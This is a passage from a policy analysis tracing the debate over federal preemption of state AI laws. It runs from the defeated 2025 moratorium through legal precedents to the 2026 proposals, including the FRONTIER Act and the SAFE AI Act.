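- **Voice cloning.** Cochrane, a Heritage Foundation researcher, warned in his Fox News article that the House clause put Tennessee's ELVIS Act at risk. According to Hayden, the act added a person's voice to an existing state law that already protected names, photographs and likenesses in any medium. That basic right would probably have survived the House clause, since a human mimic can violate it too. Any provision aimed at the makers of cloning software would have been much more exposed.
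- **Children on social media.** At least 12 states required parental consent or age checks for minors on social media, by Cochrane's count. He argued that TikTok's "For You" feed counts as an automated decision system, so a court might treat these laws as regulating one. This seems a stretch for a rule about who may open an account. It is a much better argument about a law that restricts what a recommendation algorithm may show a child. Tabin (2025), in *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*, was more careful than Cochrane and said only that the moratorium would "quite possibly" reach social media protections.
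- **Profiling.** Connecticut and Minnesota let consumers opt out of profiling that feeds automated decisions with serious consequences. Frazier and Thierer said general privacy laws would survive but conceded that AI-specific provisions inside them might not. An opt-out that applies only to automated decisions looks like one of those provisions. The critics were probably right about this case.

Some warnings about the moratorium were overstated. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3 to 1 Margin* said it would "sweep away" laws including those against AI-generated child pornography. Tabin, who also opposed the moratorium, told Vermont legislators that the House's exemption for criminal penalties would keep such laws enforceable. The warning was more plausible for Cruz's Senate version, which dropped that exemption, although a state could still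 have used a general ban on child pornography.

These disputes weaken the claim that existing law was enough, even where the state laws would have survived in the end. A company facing an enforcement action could have raised the moratorium as a defense, and the state would have had to litigate that defense before addressing the harm.

### Earlier pauses and preemption laws

Thierer's favorite precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. It stopped states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access or "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce, such as a tax on online sales that did not apply to the same sales in a shop. Congress kept renewing the original three-year pause and made it permanent in 2016.

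Of the three laws that Thierer and Frazier relied on most, the 1998 act is the closest to the AI moratorium. It bound the states, it began as a temporary measure, and Congress did not replace the banned taxes with federal ones. But it covered only taxes, so a state could still prosecute an online seller under a law written specifically for the internet. The AI clause would have suspended nearly every kind of AI-specific rule. The 1998 act also let states that already taxed internet access keep doing so for years, while the House clause would have stopped enforcement of existing AI laws at once. The act's history suggests that a temporary pause can be hard to end once an industry depends on it.

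The Telecommunications Act of 1996 is a weaker comparison. It permanently bars any state or local rule that prohibits a company from providing telecommunications service. Congress wanted to open markets that local monopolies had controlled. States kept the power to protect consumers and public safety, as long as they treated competitors alike. Frazier and Thierer wrote that Congress did not substitute a new regulatory regime when it preempted the states in the 1990s. Congress had little need to do so in telecommunications, because the Federal Communications Commission already regulated the industry. No comparable agency existed for AI in 2025.

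The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 restrained federal regulators, not states. It limited the Federal Aviation Administration's power to write safety rules for the passengers of private spacecraft, though the agency could still act after a serious accident and protect people on the ground. The limit was to last eight years, but Congress has extended it several times and it now runs until 2028. The act is a good precedent for Thierer's 2024 proposal, which would have held back federal regulators as well as states, but a poor one for a clause that left federal regulators alone. In the Lawfare article, he and Frazier correctly said that the act concerned federal rules, but in his testimony Thierer mentioned only "regulators", which hid the fact that they were federal.

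Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at a wider set of cases, from aviation and nuclear power to food labels, and found that Congress does not typically override state law without supplying a federal rule. When food makers feared differing state rules on nutrition labels in the late 1980s, for example, Congress wrote tough national rules and let the states enforce them. Fu and Phillips-Robins did not discuss the 1998 tax act, which is an exception to their pattern. Airline deregulation in 1978 is a partial exception. Congress cut federal control of fares and routes and barred states from regulating them, but federal safety regulation continued.

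They also raised a constitutional problem. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate and must regulate private actors as well. It applied that rule in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) to strike down a federal law that stopped states from legalizing sports betting. The AI clause might still have passed this test. The Court explained in *Murphy* that the airline law was valid because it gave airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules, and a judge could have read the AI clause as giving AI companies a similar right.

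The three precedents therefore support one of the think tanks' claims, that Congress can pause state action without writing a full code of its own, but none was nearly as broad as the House clause. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warned supporters of preemption that a national regime can produce a single slow regulator. Critics have long accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of holding back its industry in this way.

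### Interstate commerce and the states' right to experiment

A developer trains a single model at great expense and sells access to it everywhere, so a state that regulates training affects customers in all the others. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute described this as spillover. Customers in other states cannot vote out the legislators responsible, and those legislators have little reason to consider the burdens on people elsewhere. Frazier and Thierer made the same complaint about California's SB 1047, which they said would have let the state dictate AI development nationwide. A Cato Institute scholar wrote that AI is "almost always" a matter of interstate commerce and therefore "an inherently federal issue".

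Congress has the power to regulate AI because AI is interstate commerce, but that does not by itself prevent states from regulating it until Congress acts. In the meantime, states are limited by the dormant Commerce Clause, a court doctrine that restricts state laws burdening interstate commerce. The Supreme Court read that doctrine narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a California law that banned the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, wherever the farm was. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their barns lived elsewhere.

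The pork producers argued that these effects outside California made the law invalid. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule. The Court also refused, 5 to 4, to let the producers proceed with a separate claim that the law's burdens outweighed its benefits. A state AI law that applies to any company selling in the state, without favoring local firms, looks much like the pork law. Frazier and Thierer had called SB 1047 "constitutionally problematic", and after *Ross* that would have been difficult to prove in court. But the decision helps their political argument, because if judges will not stop one state from setting rules for the rest, companies that want relief have to get it from Congress.

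Opponents answered that states are "laboratories of democracy" that can try out policies on a small scale, and that they have a duty to protect their residents while Congress does nothing. Many who made this argument were conservatives. Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, praised the "50 laboratories of democracy" in an interview with The Washington Stand, a Christian news site. Haskins, a senior fellow at the Heartland Institute, asked fellow conservatives in *Federalism doesn't end with artificial intelligence* whether they were being consistent with their principles. Heartland is a free-market think tank that might have been expected to support the moratorium.

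The laboratory argument works best when a law's effects stay in the state that passes it. If Illinois restricts AI therapists, for example, other states can watch what happens to patients there. They have no such comparison when California changes how a company trains its only model, because every state gets the same model. Frazier and Thierer replied that states could still experiment with technology-neutral laws, but this would not have helped Illinois, which was concerned specifically with AI therapists.

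Fu and Phillips-Robins think the case for national rules is strongest for the development of large models, a national market with high fixed costs, and much weaker for uses such as housing and insurance, where states know the local market. They add that an outlier state should justify federal action only if its rule is flawed and likely to become the national standard. Vermont's 2014 law on labeling genetically modified food came close enough to meeting that test. Congress replaced it with a weaker federal rule less than a month after it took effect, which suggests that lawmakers can deal with an outlier when it appears, without banning state rules ten years ahead.

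When the two researchers wrote in September 2025, no state had yet imposed broad rules on frontier models. New York has since enacted the RAISE Act. Hayden reports that it requires developers to tell the attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours and forbids releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The act regulates the product itself, so the spillover argument applies to it more strongly than to any state law that existed when the Senate voted.

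The think tanks' argument changed after the vote. On 18 September 2025, Thierer (2025) and Frazier (2025) testified at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing subtitled "A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Thierer now emphasized a national policy framework. Five days later, in *A Framework to Govern AI Innovation*, Frazier (2025) discussed how to make room for policy experiments within a federal system that constrains both Washington and the states. This was closer to the laboratory argument than the Lawfare article had been. The R Street Institute's *Congress Has Fresh Chance to Address AI Governance* was less conciliatory, attributing some of the opposition to preemption to "basic misunderstandings" of American federalism.

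Some conservative critics agreed with the think tanks more than the fight over the clause suggested. Cochrane thought California and Colorado were imposing "European-style" rules and wanted Congress to block bills modeled on theirs. Hayden called federal preemption a normal part of American life but objected to the moratorium's breadth. A moratorium limited to the development of frontier models might have won over such critics, and Thierer had named that as his minimum in April 2025. The House clause was much broader, covering chatbots, hiring software and perhaps children's social media feeds, where the interstate argument was weakest and state legislators had the most at stake.

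## The campaign for federal preemption after the vote

The moratorium's supporters did not see the 99–1 vote as a rejection of their idea. In *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, James Erwin, who runs Americans for Tax Reform's technology arm, Digital Liberty, attributed the margin to an agreement to drop the issue for the sake of the wider budget bill. He found no fault with the clause and wanted Congress to put it in the next reconciliation bill, which House Speaker Mike Johnson had promised for the fall. He told Republicans who objected on federalist grounds that if Congress did not set the rules, California would.

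Others blamed the opposition. The day after the vote, Edward Longe of the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute wrote a newspaper column, *AI Regulation's State-by-State Chaos Shows the Need for Federal Leadership* (Longe and Barkley 2025). It said the state officials and groups that had organized against preemption were "protecting turf". That may be true of the 40 attorneys general, whose enforcement powers were at stake, but not of most of the 100-plus organizations the column also mentioned, which had no such powers. Adam Thierer wrote, in a passage that the R Street Institute excerpted, that the defeat would "hobble" Americans' ability to benefit from computing and to compete abroad.

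### Thierer's September proposal

Thierer had a more detailed plan by 18 September 2025, when he testified to a House Judiciary subcommittee. Thierer (2025), in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, told Congress that it could either try the moratorium again or preempt particular kinds of state law. If it chose the second course, he wanted it to do the following:

- Preempt state rules on frontier labs and models, and leave their safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
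- Preempt state laws that demand bias audits or impact assessments before an AI system has harmed anyone. Any such rules should be federal.
- Have NIST and CAISI run a standing working group on the subjects left to the states, such as child safety, so that states would at least share definitions.

This would have blocked much less than the House clause. New York's RAISE Act falls under the first point and Colorado's impact assessments under the second, but Illinois's restriction on AI therapists falls under neither, so it would probably have survived. Thierer wanted Congress to govern the development of AI, while states could punish harmful uses under general laws.

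Thierer also made a newer argument for federal control of frontier models. He said state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. That is a good reason to want a federal safety body, but it justifies preempting state laws only if that body can do more than give advice. CAISI worked with AI companies on a voluntary basis. Thierer said Congress could give it more authority and money, but he did not say what that authority should be.

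He accepted that Congress could consider "light-touch" federal rules alongside preemption, including transparency requirements and tailored liability rules. In May he and Kevin Frazier had left such rules for later. But he did not make preemption depend on them, so Congress could have followed his advice by passing another moratorium without any federal rules.

### The defense bill and the executive order

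Republican leaders soon tried again to preempt state AI laws. By 17 November, House leaders were considering adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill, according to a Center for American Progress report. Two days later, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans were again promoting language against the enforcement of these laws. President Trump called for a single federal standard the same month.

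The sponsors tried to add preemption to the defense bill. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members are reluctant to vote it down over one provision, but unlike a reconciliation bill, it generally needs 60 votes in the Senate. When *AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) discussed the attempt on 24 November, the sponsors had not published their text, so outsiders could not tell which state laws it would displace or whether it offered any federal rules in return. Bullock, who works for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), thought the attempt was unlikely to succeed. Congress passed the defense bill without the preemption provision.

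Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. A president cannot repeal state laws this way, so the order told federal agencies to use their existing powers against those laws. Six months later, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a libertarian-leaning technology think tank, reviewed the results in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) and found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline.

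| Agency | What the order asked for | Progress by 22 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department | A task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Set up on 9 January |
| Commerce Department | A list of "onerous" state AI laws, and a notice denying BEAD broadband money to states that have them | Neither published |
| Federal Trade Commission | A statement on how its power over deceptive practices preempts certain state laws | Promised "very soon" in April, but not issued |
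| Federal Communications Commission | A proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws | Waiting for the Commerce list |

The task force's first case was against Colorado's AI act. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and three days after that the court blocked enforcement. Jung counted this as a win for the task force. It was an easier win than one against a state determined to defend its law would be, because Colorado had already agreed not to enforce the act, and in May the state replaced it.

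Jung doubted that lawsuits could substitute for preemption. Each suit attacks one law, and the plaintiff has to prove that law unlawful. In Colorado, the government had also relied on a private company to sue first. He thought only Congress had the authority to preempt state laws broadly. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute likewise argued that Congress should set the framework for AI. In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?* (2026), she called executive orders "impermanent" and considered both they and a patchwork of state laws the wrong approach to AI policy. Neither writer objected to the executive order's goal. Another Cato Institute post, in March, noted with apparent approval that the order let states keep enforcing generally applicable laws.

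### The White House framework and Blackburn's draft

The campaign's allies organized two open letters in early 2026. In January, Thierer signed the first, the *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group that the Koch brothers founded. Other signatories included Erwin, the Consumer Choice Center, and two trade associations whose members include large technology companies, the Consumer Technology Association and NetChoice. Like the business letter of June 2025, this one therefore mixes the views of policy analysts with those of the industry that would benefit from preemption.

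In the second letter, dated 24 March, the signatories urged Congress to adopt the four-page National Policy Framework for AI, which the White House had published days earlier. The coalition had moved from arguing for preemption in January to backing the president's version of it. The copy from Independent Women (2026) lists Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute near the top, just below Americans for Prosperity.

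The framework recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It would exempt generally applicable laws, including those that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud. States would keep control over data center zoning and their own use of AI. Other recommendations covered subjects such as parental controls, scams, copyright, free speech and job training. According to the Cato post, the framework also recommended that national security agencies acquire enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for the risks. The post did not mention any new safety duty for the companies that build these models.

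Critics charged that the plan took power from the states and gave the public nothing in return. On 8 April, Chilson (2026) replied in *Four Pages That Could Reshape American AI Policy* that they were ignoring six of the plan's seven sections. But those sections mostly offer protections in other areas. A law against scams does not replace a state rule on testing a frontier model, so the critics had a point about the laws that preemption was most likely to remove.

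Chilson was more persuasive on the charge that preemption would give AI companies immunity. Critics had compared it to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. Chilson pointed out that Section 230 limited lawsuits under existing law, whereas the framework would leave existing tort law alone and block only new state duties and new grounds for suing. Someone harmed by a chatbot could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. But if that claim failed because the harm was of a new kind, the state might not be able to create a new ground for suing that covered it.

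Allied groups liked the framework, though some objected to parts of it. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* praised the framework's single national standard. The Cato post welcomed the framework's light touch but objected to its call for age checks, citing computer scientists who doubt that age verification can protect privacy. The author also saw "apparent hypocrisy" in the administration asking Congress to stop officials from coercing AI companies during its own dispute with Anthropic.

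Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a very different plan on 18 March. Her draft ran to nearly 300 pages and, as Roll Call (2026) reported, would have placed a duty of care on AI developers and ended the legal protections for websites that host users' posts. *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, noted that the draft would preempt certain state AI rules but explicitly let states pass stronger protections.

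Blackburn's draft was unattractive to the think tanks because it would have given companies a broad federal duty to prevent foreseeable harm and still let states add to it. The Cato post contrasted the White House plan with Blackburn's, which it treated as a "heavy-handed, all-encompassing federal AI statute". Blackburn and the think tanks now agreed that Congress should write a national law, but they disagreed about what it should require. She had helped defeat preemption in July 2025 because it came without federal protections, and her draft included more of them than market-oriented groups wanted.

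Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell took a quieter approach with a bill that would make CAISI permanent by law and have it help agencies develop voluntary practices for AI. Jung thought this could let federal agencies occupy the whole field and implicitly displace state laws. That seems doubtful, because courts usually look for thorough federal regulation before they infer that Congress has left no room for the states, and voluntary guidance is a weak basis for that finding.

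### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had defended the 2025 clause, changed his approach more than most of its supporters. In early June 2026, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the pause would last three years. The House had wanted ten. The pause would apply only to state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, so states could still enforce general laws and rules on how people deploy or use AI. In return, developers of frontier models would have to meet new federal requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that Illinois had recently passed its own frontier safety bill, so states were already legislating in the area that the draft would have closed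 to them.

A question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) listed two California laws that the draft would affect. One requires AI developers of any size to publish summaries of their training data. The draft would have required transparency only from frontier developers, exempting startups and open-source projects from the training-data requirement. The other law requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. The draft would have preempted part of that law and had NIST write voluntary standards instead.

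The watermarking law also shows how hard it can be to separate development from use. A watermark appears on what a finished product generates, but the developer may have to build the tool that adds it. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, raised the question of where to draw this line in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. It also asked whether transparency was enough to govern frontier risks and whether states would keep enough room to deal with other problems.

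Huddleston welcomed the draft as a sign that Congress was taking up its proper role, but she did not endorse its contents. She wanted a framework that presumes people are free to use AI and responds narrowly to specific problems. LawAI called the draft the best federal design so far for governing frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written because it preempted too much and gave federal authorities too little power. Jung also found resistance from a House commission on AI, which said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Its co-chair Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, denounced any attempt to preempt the states. Anthropic wanted courts to read preemption narrowly and resolve doubts in the states' favor. Jung concluded that compromise was necessary but might still not produce a law.

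### Export controls and the FRONTIER Act

The Trump administration then gave the think tanks a different reason to want a federal safety law. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had suggested releasing advanced models only after developers proved them safe, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for drugs. Thierer and Chilson opposed the idea in Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. They pointed to beta blockers, heart drugs that the FDA approved years after Europe did, a delay estimated to have caused thousands of deaths a year. The example is a fair warning about delay, but it is little help in judging the opposite risk that worries supporters of licensing, releasing a product that does great harm.

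The administration withdrew Hassett's remarks, but on Friday 12 June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to comply. Thierer and Chilson responded that weekend in Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*. They blamed Anthropic for stirring up panic about AI but condemned the government's action as arbitrary and unexplained. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* included their warning that companies would become slower to release new models.

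Thierer and Chilson wanted Congress to write a "balanced statutory framework for frontier model safety", with clear standards, transparent procedures and civilian control. This went further than Thierer's September testimony, when he said Congress might consider new federal safety rules. It also differed from the bargain Obernolte and Trahan offered, because Thierer and Chilson now wanted a federal law partly to protect AI companies from the federal government, whether or not it also removed state rules. They did not say whether the Obernolte–Trahan draft, then less than two weeks old, would be enough. Cato's Juan Londoño shared their alarm about the administration. In July, Londoño (2026) suggested in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* that the administration's approach might be worse than an FDA for AI.

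On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier-model part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation explained that the bill's requirements depend on a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also need certification that they follow a chosen safety framework. An outside body would judge whether the very largest developers' internal safety practices were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

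The FRONTIER Act would replace state rules with a uniform national standard on "transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. The federal deadline for reporting safety incidents would presumably replace New York's 72-hour deadline.

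This was much closer to what Thierer and Chilson had asked for than export controls were, because it put the duties into a statute and did not require a license for every release. But it included measures that market-oriented groups had resisted. A single federal audit would avoid the differing state audits that Frazier and Thierer had complained about, but it would still cost money. The emergency power would belong to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the export controls in June.

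Groups that favored stronger safety rules were divided. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI audits, praised the bill's narrower preemption and its auditing provisions in a statement that Capitol Releases collected. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption of state safeguards and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

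LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI than before but expected slow progress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continued opposition to regulation as one obstacle.

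### After the midterms

Erwin had warned in 2025 that Democrats could win the midterms "and with them the argument". They won both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January. Broad preemption without federal rules is therefore very unlikely for the next two years, but other kinds of preemption may still be possible. Trahan and other Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, and *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith 2026) suggests that the new Congress could produce a federal standard, even if it did not end the patchwork of state laws.

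On 19 November, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would deliberately preserve the patchwork of state AI laws. It would require frontier labs to have safety frameworks and report incidents, impose civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

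Under a federal ceiling, a company that sells one model nationwide could follow the federal rules and ignore stricter state rules on the same subject, while under a floor it would have to meet both. Market-oriented groups that had come to accept some federal safety duties hoped to get uniform rules in return, but the SAFE AI Act would impose the duties without making the rules uniform.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general law preempting state AI rules. The SAFE AI Act is only an outline, and its sponsors are still taking advice on the text. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a Democratic-controlled House and Senate, and Trump could still veto it.
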